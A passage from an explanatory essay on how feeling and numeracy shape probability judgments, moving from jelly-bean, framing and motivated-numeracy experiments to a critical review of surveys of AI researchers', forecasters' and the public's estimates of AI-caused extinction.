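In the classic example of feeling overriding a simple probability, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict between intuitive and rational processing*, offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. People could draw from a small bowl, where 1 bean in 10 was red, or a large one with more red beans but worse odds. *Innumeracy and incentives*, a later paper on the same effect, reports that 40% of people chose the large bowl when 7 of its 100 beans were red, and 61% chose it when 9 were.

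Many of these people knew that the large bowl had worse odds, but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Their feeling changed their choice without necessarily changing their estimate, as with the frightened flyer.

In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Ellen Peters and colleagues tested whether numeracy protects people from this kind of mistake. Less numerate students were more likely to choose the larger bowl. Their ratings of a student's work also depended more on whether the exam mark was given as the percentage of answers that were right or wrong. A numerate person who reads "26% incorrect" can easily turn it into "74% correct", which probably weakens the bad impression. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, differences in general intelligence couldn't explain these results.

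Zhu and Feldman repeated the 2006 paper's four experiments with 860 Americans. In *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, Chambers (2023) judged the replication broadly successful. More numerate people were less affected by the wording of the marks and less likely to choose the larger bowl. Another experiment compared frequencies with percentages, the change of wording that made forensic clinicians more cautious about Mr Jones. Numeracy made a clear difference there when Zhu and Feldman used the full range of scores, but not when they divided people into high and low scorers, as the original researchers had.

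Numeracy's influence on the wording effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. A study would need very roughly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size. When Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025) retested eleven findings about numeracy in *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, they had 209 participants, so it isn't surprising that they found no significant influence on framing. They did replicate six of the findings with the original numeracy tests, including that more numerate people understand medical risks better and perceive risk more consistently.

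### A framing effect that numeracy strengthened

Some changes of wording still sway more numerate people. Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, surveyed 2,813 Americans in May 2023, when the US government had reached its legal borrowing limit and risked defaulting on its debt. They adapted the well-known problem about a threat to 600 lives. Half the respondents chose between a deal that would preserve 2 million jobs for certain and one with a 1/3 chance of preserving 6 million and a 2/3 chance of preserving none. The other half chose between the same two deals, described in terms of jobs lost.

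After allowing for education, political knowledge and other differences, Fitz and colleagues estimated how likely people were to choose each deal. These estimates imply the following chances of choosing the certain one:

| Respondents | Jobs preserved | Jobs lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate | 72% | 37% | 35 points |
| Less numerate | 63% | 44% | 19 points |

The wording influenced the more numerate group almost twice as much. Among people who read about losses, numeracy made the most difference to those who said they enjoyed thinking hard, the opposite of what one would expect if framing effects came from laziness.

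Numerate people may show a larger framing effect because they pay more attention to the numbers they see, and so respond more to whether those numbers describe gains or losses. But less numerate people may have found the question confusing and answered more or less at random, which would pull every percentage towards 50% and make any framing effect look smaller. Fitz and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check, but this wouldn't exclude people who paid attention and were still confused.

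*The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019) reports a similar result. Prospect theory is the best-known psychological theory of choice under risk, and its inventors based it on patterns of choice that seemed irrational. The 2019 study found those patterns more often among people with greater numerical ability. Here too, confusion could have hidden the same patterns in less numerate people.

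### How calculation can create a feeling

The strongest evidence that numeracy can increase the role of feeling comes from the gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. As the first section described, people rated it 9.4 out of 20 on average, but 14.9 when the other 29 outcomes cost them 5 cents. The loss lowers the average winnings from $1.75 to about $1.71:

7/36 × $9 = $1.75

29/36 × $0.05 ≈ $0.04

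In the 2006 experiments, mainly the more numerate students preferred the worse bet. The more numerate students who saw the loss also felt better about the $9, which partly explained their higher ratings. Less numerate students rated the bet about the same with or without the loss. Zhu and Feldman replicated this pattern. Sobków and colleagues' main test was not significant, but they found signs of the pattern in an exploratory analysis.

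Numerate people apparently notice that $9 is 180 times as much as 5 cents, and the comparison makes the $9 feel like a good prize. On this account, the feeling results from the calculation.

Peters and colleagues describe earlier experiments that support this explanation. Replacing the 5-cent loss with a 5-cent gain had much the same effect, so people weren't just excited by the possibility of losing. The effect was smaller with a 25-cent loss, which makes $9 look less impressive. When people saw both bets side by side, they preferred the one without the loss, because they could then compare the two.

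Peters and colleagues then gave the bets to professionals. The 58 accountants, who averaged 32.5 years' experience, rated the bet 7.4 without the loss and 10.5 with it. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, but 80 actuaries, whose job is to price risk, also preferred the worse bet and felt better about the $9 when the bet included the loss.

In a further experiment with members of the public, the researchers asked some people how much bigger $9 was than 5 cents before they rated the bet. The question raised ratings among both more and less numerate people. Printing the amounts in larger type did not have the same effect, so noticing the numbers doesn't seem to be enough. Less numerate people could make the comparison but were less likely to do so without a prompt.

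These people rated how attractive the bet was, and none of them misjudged the probability of winning, since the bet stated it. But a comparison can similarly change how people feel about a risk. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a dam failing may mean little to someone until they learn that the safety standard is 1 in a million. It may then seem alarming, even though they still believe the chance is 1 in 10,000.

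Comparisons can also reassure people. Peters and colleagues describe a study in which women estimated their own chance of breast cancer, often far too high, and then felt relieved and less at risk when they saw the real figure. More and less numerate women reacted similarly, which Peters and colleagues attribute to a strong motivation to understand a risk to oneself. If that's right, numeracy may affect feelings about serious dangers less than feelings about a $9 bet.

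### How emotion flattens the response to probability

People's choices don't usually respond to probabilities in proportion. They treat small chances as if they were larger and large chances as if they were smaller. Psychologists describe this with a probability weighting function, which converts each stated probability p into a decision weight w, the probability that people seem to act on. A simple version is

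logit(w) = γ × logit(p)

If γ is 1, people act on the stated probabilities. As γ gets closer to 0, all the weights move towards 50%, and people's choices depend less on how likely the outcome is.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that outcomes that arouse strong feelings flatten this function. Their participants preferred an unemotional prize, such as cash, to an emotional one when either prize was certain, but preferred the emotional prize when the chance of winning was small. Their preference should not have reversed if they gave a small chance the same weight whatever the prize was.

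In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment on electric shocks, described in the first section, raising the chance from 1% to 99% raised the payment to avoid losing $20 from $1 to $18, but raised the payment to avoid a shock only from $7 to $10. The formula comes close to these figures with a γ of 0.63 for the money and 0.08 for the shock, if avoiding a shock that is sure to happen is worth $17. It also gives estimates for chances that the report of the experiment doesn't cover.

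| Stated chance | Weight for losing $20 | Payment to avoid it | Weight for the shock | Payment to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $1.05 | 41% | $6.95 |
| 10% | 20% | $4.00 | 46% | $7.75 |
| 50% | 50% | $10.00 | 50% | $8.50 |
| 99% | 95% | $18.95 | 59% | $10.05 |

Raising the chance from 1% to 10% nearly quadruples what people would pay to protect their money, but raises what they would pay to avoid the shock by only about 11%. They seem to react to the thought of the shock and give little weight to its probability.

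The researchers had told people that the chance of a shock was 1%, so a weight of 41% doesn't mean they believed it was 41%. Even if people's stated probabilities were flattened in the same way, they would not always become more pessimistic. With a γ of 0.8, an estimate of 2% would rise to about 4%, but an estimate of 90% would fall to about 85%. Strong feeling could therefore make someone's estimate of a likely disaster too low, whereas in the model from the first section, dislike of a hazard raises every estimate.

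### Numeracy and probability weighting

Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014), in *Feeling the numbers*, used people's valuations of insurance to study whether numeracy counteracts this flattening. According to Traczyk's (2015) summary, more numerate people gave probabilities weights closer to the true values because their feelings varied more precisely with the probability.

On this account, numerate people still use their feelings. A 10% chance of disaster feels considerably worse to them than a 1% chance, while both may just feel bad to a less numerate person. Their judgments could be as affect-laden as anyone else's and still be more accurate, because their feelings match the probabilities more closely.

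Feelings can also come from something unrelated to the risk. Traczyk predicted that these would distort probability weighting only in less numerate people. He and Fulawka tested this in 2016 by exposing people to something frightening or neutral before they made insurance decisions. Fear flattened the weighting function among less numerate people but not among the more numerate. This is probably the best evidence that numeracy keeps some feelings out, because the researchers changed people's feelings without giving them information about the risk. It suggests that a numerate person would be less likely than others to let a sad newspaper story influence an unrelated decision about risk. However, the probabilities in the insurance decisions were known, whereas Tversky and Johnson's readers had to come up with the numbers themselves.

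### Numeracy and the affect heuristic

Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether numeracy is linked to the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. They gave 41 Swedish university students the Berlin Numeracy Test, an intelligence test and several other tests, and had them rate the risks and benefits of 64 activities. More numerate students showed a weaker inverse relation (a correlation of about 0.4), as one would expect if they relied less on the affect heuristic. When the researchers controlled for intelligence, the link disappeared.

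"Disappeared" may be too strong. The reported correlations imply that a link of about 0.15 remained, and a sample of 41 is too small to distinguish that from zero or from a moderate effect. But there is little evidence that numeracy itself helped, rather than general intelligence, of which it is a part.

A better predictor was cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, students who did better on such questions showed a weaker inverse relation (a correlation of 0.32). With so few students, the true correlation could be almost anywhere from zero to well over 0.5.

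Cognitive reflection could matter more than numeracy because rating the risk of skydiving on a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't require arithmetic. Someone who can convert odds into percentages would have no reason to do so. To keep feeling out of the rating, they would have to stop and doubt their first impression.

Numerate people tend to see less risk in some hazards. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a study of more than 2,000 people, numeracy correlated at −0.32 with perceived risk, and more numerate people also worried less. But worry and perceived risk were so closely correlated (0.81) that it's difficult to tell whether less worry lowered the risk judgments or a better grasp of small percentages reduced the worry.

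### Motivated numeracy

People may also use their skill with numbers to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They gave each person a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. Some people saw a study of a cream for skin rashes, while others saw one on whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

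*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants in these experiments see only the first two columns of numbers. The obvious shortcuts are to compare 223 with 75 or 223 with 107, and both suggest that gun control increases crime. The percentages suggest the opposite, since crime was less likely to rise in cities with gun control.

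More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. Answers to the gun problem depended more on people's politics. Liberals did better when the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when they showed that it increased crime. This political gap was larger among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues called the effect motivated numeracy.

They explain it with identity-protective cognition, the idea that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their standing in groups they care about. One person's opinion about guns has practically no influence on crime, but they may lose friends over it. So it can be in a person's interest to believe what their friends believe, and someone good with numbers has more ways to interpret the evidence to fit those beliefs.

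It's debatable whether the numerate participants reasoned badly. A supporter of gun control who sees that the shortcut makes it look harmful may check the percentages and find the correct answer, while an opponent may be satisfied with the shortcut. Both would then be choosing when to think hard rather than distorting a calculation. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) similarly argues that Kahan's explanation involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning.

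### Has motivated numeracy replicated?

Kahan's finding that people are usually more accurate when the right answer suits their politics has held up well. But most later studies have not found that numeracy makes this bias worse.

Ballarini and Sloman reported early on that they had failed to replicate the effect, but a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) disputed whether their replication was convincing. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) didn't find the effect either. The same objection is harder to make against this study, because its plans were published in advance and, according to Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, its sample was large enough to detect the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found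 political bias among 746 people, but no more of it among the highly numerate.

The most persuasive null result comes from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues, so their result doesn't depend on one topic or on the sort of people who volunteer for online surveys. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics.

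Strömbäck and colleagues found a partial exception. In their Swedish sample of about 1,200 people, numeracy reduced political bias in a problem about refugees and crime but increased it in one about gender quotas. A limit of 45 seconds per problem did not change the bias on either topic. Time pressure should have strengthened a bias that came from a quick emotional reaction and weakened one that came from careful rationalisation. The opposite effects of numeracy could mean that the process depends on the topic, or they could be chance, since each topic had only one problem.

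*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* helps to reconcile these findings by measuring both the size of people's errors and how strongly their attitudes biased those errors in one direction. More numerate people made smaller errors overall, but numeracy did not change the strength of that bias.

The difficulty of the task may matter more than the skill of the person. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a problem with a table of figures on whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. Explaining how to calculate the percentages reduced political bias only slightly, but printing them in the table reduced it a lot. Many people probably fall back on what they already believe when the arithmetic is too much trouble. For a controversial catastrophe, though, there is often no table from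 which to calculate the right percentage.

### Why identity is different from affect

Identity can change how someone reads evidence even if they have no feelings about the hazard. Suppose a man has no strong feelings about guns, but all his friends think gun control is useless. He may accept weak evidence for their view because he wants to fit in. A researcher would have to change how he feels about guns to find out whether affect shapes his estimate, and change what his friends believe or move him to a different group to find out whether identity does.

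Feeling and group identity overlap in practice. A person who grows up among people who hate nuclear power will probably learn to hate it too, and may find it upsetting to disagree with them. But political bias in reading a table alone is not evidence of the affect heuristic. It may not even be evidence of identity, because someone with good reasons to expect a result can reasonably be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs and still found that people did better when the answer suited their politics, so those beliefs probably don't explain all of the bias.

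Kahan and colleagues also stress that few questions of fact become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work, for example. Identity is therefore a much more plausible influence on people's estimates of a risk when believing in that risk marks them as members of a group.

### From gambles to catastrophes

Numeracy seems to help most when a calculation can expose the mistake, as with the larger bowl of beans or an exam mark given as 26% wrong. It also seems to limit the influence of irrelevant fear on insurance decisions. There is little evidence that it weakens the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit any more than general intelligence does, or that it reduces political bias. It can also strengthen feelings that come from comparing numbers, and perhaps some framing effects.

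Almost all of these experiments gave people the numbers. A person choosing between bowls of jelly beans knows the odds and only has to use them. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the hard part is estimating the odds, and feeling can affect that estimate before there is anything to calculate. In the last section's example, someone who raised each of four 50% steps to 60% ended up with 13% instead of 6%, and being good at multiplication wouldn't have prevented that.

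Most of this research also compares numerate people with people who struggle to work out a simple percentage. Nearly all nuclear engineers and climate scientists would score at the top of these tests, so numeracy can't explain much of the disagreement among them, though it could explain part of the difference between experts and the public. But the results for the accountants and actuaries come closest to showing how highly numerate specialists respond, and a meaningless comparison still influenced how they felt.

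Numeracy makes it easier to spot contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year and also at 20% over the next 50 years. An annual chance of 0.1% comes to only about 5% over 50 years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), while 20% over 50 years requires about 0.45% a year. A numerate person will notice that the two figures conflict and change at least one of them. But arithmetic doesn't determine which one to change, and someone who dreads the disaster may well keep the 20%.

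## What AI extinction probabilities do experts, forecasters and the public report?

In surveys since 2022, median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad range from 1 in 30 million to about 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in whom the researchers asked, which event they asked about and what form of answer they requested.

The best-known survey is by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament between specialists and superforecasters, generalists who had done very well in past forecasting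 tournaments.

The highest figures come from people with a special interest in the subject. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. A month later, Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a talk at Harvard and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is the main source on disasters short of extinction.

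| Date | Sample | Event | Deadline | Form of answer | Median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Percentage | 3% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Percentage | 0.38% |
| By 2023 | 912 college graduates | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Percentage | 2% |
| By 2023 | College graduates from the same sample | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | "1 in X", after examples of unlikely events | 1 in 30 million |
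| October 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Percentage | 5% (16.2%) |
| October 2023 | 661 AI authors | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Percentage | 10% |
| October 2023 | 655 AI authors | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Next 100 years | Percentage | 5% |
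| October 2023 | 2,704 AI authors | Machines that outdo people at every task have an "extremely bad" impact, such as extinction, assuming such machines exist | None | Five percentages adding up to 100 | 5% (9%) |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Percentage | 25% (34%) |
| March 2026 | 89 people at the Harvard talk, before it began | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming largely unimpeded development | None | Choice of seven ranges | 40–60% |
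| May–June 2026 | The panel's experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Percentage | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| May–June 2026 | The panel's experts, superforecasters and public | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Percentage | 62%, 70% and 35% |

### What the AI authors' 5% means

The median answer to the most general extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high figures. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, for example, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%. Headlines usually quote the median, which gives the middle of the range of answers when they are ranked but doesn't show how much researchers disagree.

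Small differences in opinion can also shift a median a lot. The median was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, but 10% when the question specified that people had been unable to control AI. Logically, the second figure should not be higher, since loss of control is only one of the ways that AI could cause extinction. But 47% of researchers gave at least 10% on the general question, and 51% did on the loss-of-control question. Most people presumably answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. That difference could easily be chance, because AI Impacts put the questions to different random groups.

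If the difference is real, it could arise without fear, because people are less likely to overlook a cause that has been named. For example, mechanics given a diagram of the causes of car trouble greatly underestimated how likely the missing causes were.

The event in these questions is also broader than extinction. A researcher who thinks AI will leave everyone alive but powerless could reasonably answer 30% and still put extinction below 1%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that it isn't clear how much of respondents' probability is for literal extinction. She adds that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. The tournament asked about extinction alone, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

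The figures have been fairly stable. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although a separate survey of machine learning researchers in 2019 found 2%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and researchers' forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task was 13 years earlier in the second survey than in the first. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to have appeared yet.

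### Do the respondents represent the field?

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so the median could be misleading if worried researchers were more willing to respond. That response rate isn't unusual for a large survey of specialists, and the rate for a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 was 4%.

A response bias wouldn't have to be enormous to raise the median. On the question about long-run impact, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of the people invited, and the true median would be below 5%. Response rates can differ that much between groups. Women, for instance, responded at about 66% of the average rate.

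AI Impacts has some good evidence against a bias of this kind. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Most persuasively, the median was also 5% among respondents who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for the figure. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond and gave higher probabilities, so their underrepresentation would make the overall figure too low. The true median could still be 2% or 3%, but it's unlikely to be close to zero.

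Some researchers declined to take the survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and chose not to answer. He thinks many of them take the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objects that some require people to assume machines will one day outdo humans at every task. The three extinction questions don't require this assumption. The question that did require it had a lower mean answer (9%) than the general extinction question (16.2%), so there is little sign that the assumption inflated the answers. But that question also asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their answers.

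Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and he is almost certainly right. The survey took about 15 minutes and covered dozens of other topics, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Grace doesn't really dispute this. She treats the figures as rough guesses but argues that they are worth having, because people often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and because governments have to act on somebody's guess. Those reasons justify running the survey, and its results make that claim very hard to defend. But her argument doesn't answer Dietterich's point, since thousands of researchers could share a worry that few of them have examined. A researcher who spends a minute on the question may well rely on a feeling, or may just repeat the 5% reported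 from an earlier survey.

Other critics told Scientific American that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' seniority made little difference to the probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes.

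Selection matters much more for the summit, because people who think extinction is very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it and are even less likely to be invited. The lowest answer among the 59 attendees was 5%, the same as the median AI author's, and nine gave 70% or more. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The question didn't mention AI, so the median answer of 25% covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. This figure gives a fair idea of opinion among people who lead work on these risks, but it isn't an estimate of AI extinction by AI experts in general.

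The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pollsters took their question from the AI Impacts survey, but they told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number. Only one range was below 5%, and it was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Forensic clinicians gave lower estimates of violence when their scale offered more options for small probabilities, so having only one such option may have raised the audience's answers. Kestin and Soares mention most of these differences, along with the advances in AI since 2023.

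### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity would move closer to agreement if they had an incentive to explain their views. Participants first made forecasts privately, then discussed them online in teams for four months. Those whose explanations their teammates found most useful won cash prizes.

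The AI experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other. Ezra Karger, who led the project, gives the figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts' median estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger recalls that some arguments made no progress. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

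Karger and colleagues say this stubbornness would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This could be a sign of affect, though people also defend opinions they have no strong feelings about.

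The expert median is imprecise because few AI experts took part. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The organisers also had trouble recruiting experts, and 42% of those who took part had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Only 9% of the superforecasters had attended one. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects who agreed to take part, not just the effect of expertise.

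Some of the disagreement may be about timing. In a later project, Karger's institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and included other terrible outcomes, such as AI causing the loss of half of humanity, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. A survey that asks only about the risk by 2100 can therefore exaggerate how much two groups disagree about whether AI will eventually do something terrible.

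### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Karger and his team also recruited 912 college graduates online. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts', and Karger wondered at first whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned by asking people online.

The researchers then went back to the graduates with a list of about ten events and their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They asked again for the chance of extinction, this time as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the earlier figures.

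The researchers changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The format alone probably has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that a risk tends to seem smaller to people as "5%" than as "1 in 20 people", so someone who wants to express a certain level of worry may choose a lower number when answering in odds. However, such an effect is far too weak to explain a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude.

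The examples probably mattered more. On a percentage scale, 2% looks small, and many people may use it to mean "very unlikely" without comparing it with the chance of being struck by lightning. Karger paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and put the probability at perhaps 15%.

The 1 in 30 million figure is not reliable evidence of what people believe. When the researchers removed the most extreme examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list. If so, they had no definite number in mind, and neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a good measure of their credence.

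Examples can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true chance of about 1 in 50,000. But nobody can check whether the examples brought the graduates closer to the true chance of extinction.

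It matters a lot whether experts would react the same way. Even if the examples lowered AI authors' answers by a factor of only 100, their median would drop from 5% to 0.05%. Karger said in September 2024 that his institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. He also described an experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, on small probabilities with known answers. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts, though Karger wasn't sure this would hold up.

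On other topics, AI researchers' answers do depend on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, the researchers' answer was 17 years from then. When they asked for the probability by particular years, the answers implied 34 years. The researchers also put a 50% chance on the automation of every task by 2047, but on the automation of every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues expect that researchers' training makes them less sensitive than the public to examples of unlikely events, which is plausible but untested.

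AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that researchers who answer 5% really mean something like 5%. Someone whose true guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if they were sincere while those who answered 5% meant something tiny. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chance to compare it with other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher figures.

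The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million, which weakens the argument about whole numbers. The argument about people who had thought a lot is also weakened, because those who already see a high risk have more reason to think about it. The high answers are harder to explain away, since a researcher who gives 50% is unlikely to mean 1 in a million, whatever examples the survey includes.

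### The public's figures for lesser disasters

The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and the superforecasters 70%, compared with 35% for the public. An event would count if it killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The public's lower figure fits poorly with the view that laypeople exaggerate technological risks and experts correct them. Superforecasters gave the highest figure for this much smaller disaster, even though they gave the lowest for extinction in the tournament.

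The public's low figure could have causes other than judgment that is less emotional than experts'. Experts may know more about how software fails in power grids and hospitals, which members of the public may never have thought about. Or the public may feel relaxed about AI because they find it useful, in which case affect would be lowering their estimates.

For the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but not the public's. The experts' median for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15% if progress is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among the AI experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. The college graduates' estimates of catastrophe,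 like their estimates of extinction, fell sharply when they saw the examples and answered in odds.

Polls with verbal answer options have produced a different picture of the public. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to cause the end of the human race, and 70% thought the same of nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a different sample that year how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely". The two polls had different time frames and answer options, and their results could be used to describe the public as either alarmed by AI or unconcerned.

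### Why the gaps don't show who is cooler

In the tournament, AI experts put the odds of extinction about eight times as high as superforecasters did. In the logit model from the first section, alarm could have multiplied the experts' odds by eight. Alternatively, a general faith that things work out, or a dislike of dramatic predictions, could have divided the superforecasters' odds by eight. Feeling may also have played no part, if the experts expected AI to become powerful sooner and be harder to control. Each of these explanations, and many mixtures of them, would produce the same two medians.

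Similar figures don't show how much feeling influenced each group either. The graduates' 2% was close to the experts' 3%, but the experts may have reached their figure after months of argument, while the graduates gave theirs in an online questionnaire and changed it when the question changed. That change doesn't show that feeling was involved, since the examples could have corrected a poor sense of what 2% means.

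None of these surveys tried to change people's feelings about AI while holding the evidence fixed. The Harvard event came closest. The audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after Nate Soares, a co-author of the book and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes and answered questions. But his talk included arguments, so the audience may have become more frightened, better informed or both, and the questionnaire had no question about how they felt.

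## Do machine learning researchers' judgments of AI show signs of affect?

No published study appears to have measured both how AI researchers feel about AI and how likely they think it is to cause human extinction. Psychologists could easily run one by asking machine learning researchers to rate AI from bad to good, as British toxicologists rated benzene and aspirin, and then to estimate the probability of extinction. A correlation wouldn't prove that feeling had changed anyone's estimate, but it would be more direct evidence than we have now, which comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers' attitudes and beliefs.

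Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came fairly close to measuring affect in experts' judgments of AI. In late 2025, 272 AI experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, and also rated their overall concern about the risks. But concern isn't a measure of affect, since a person can be concerned about something just because they think it's likely and harmful. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as usual. General unease about AI could produce high estimates across such a varied list, but so could the definition of a catastrophe, which included a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

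### Risk and benefit in 71 scenarios

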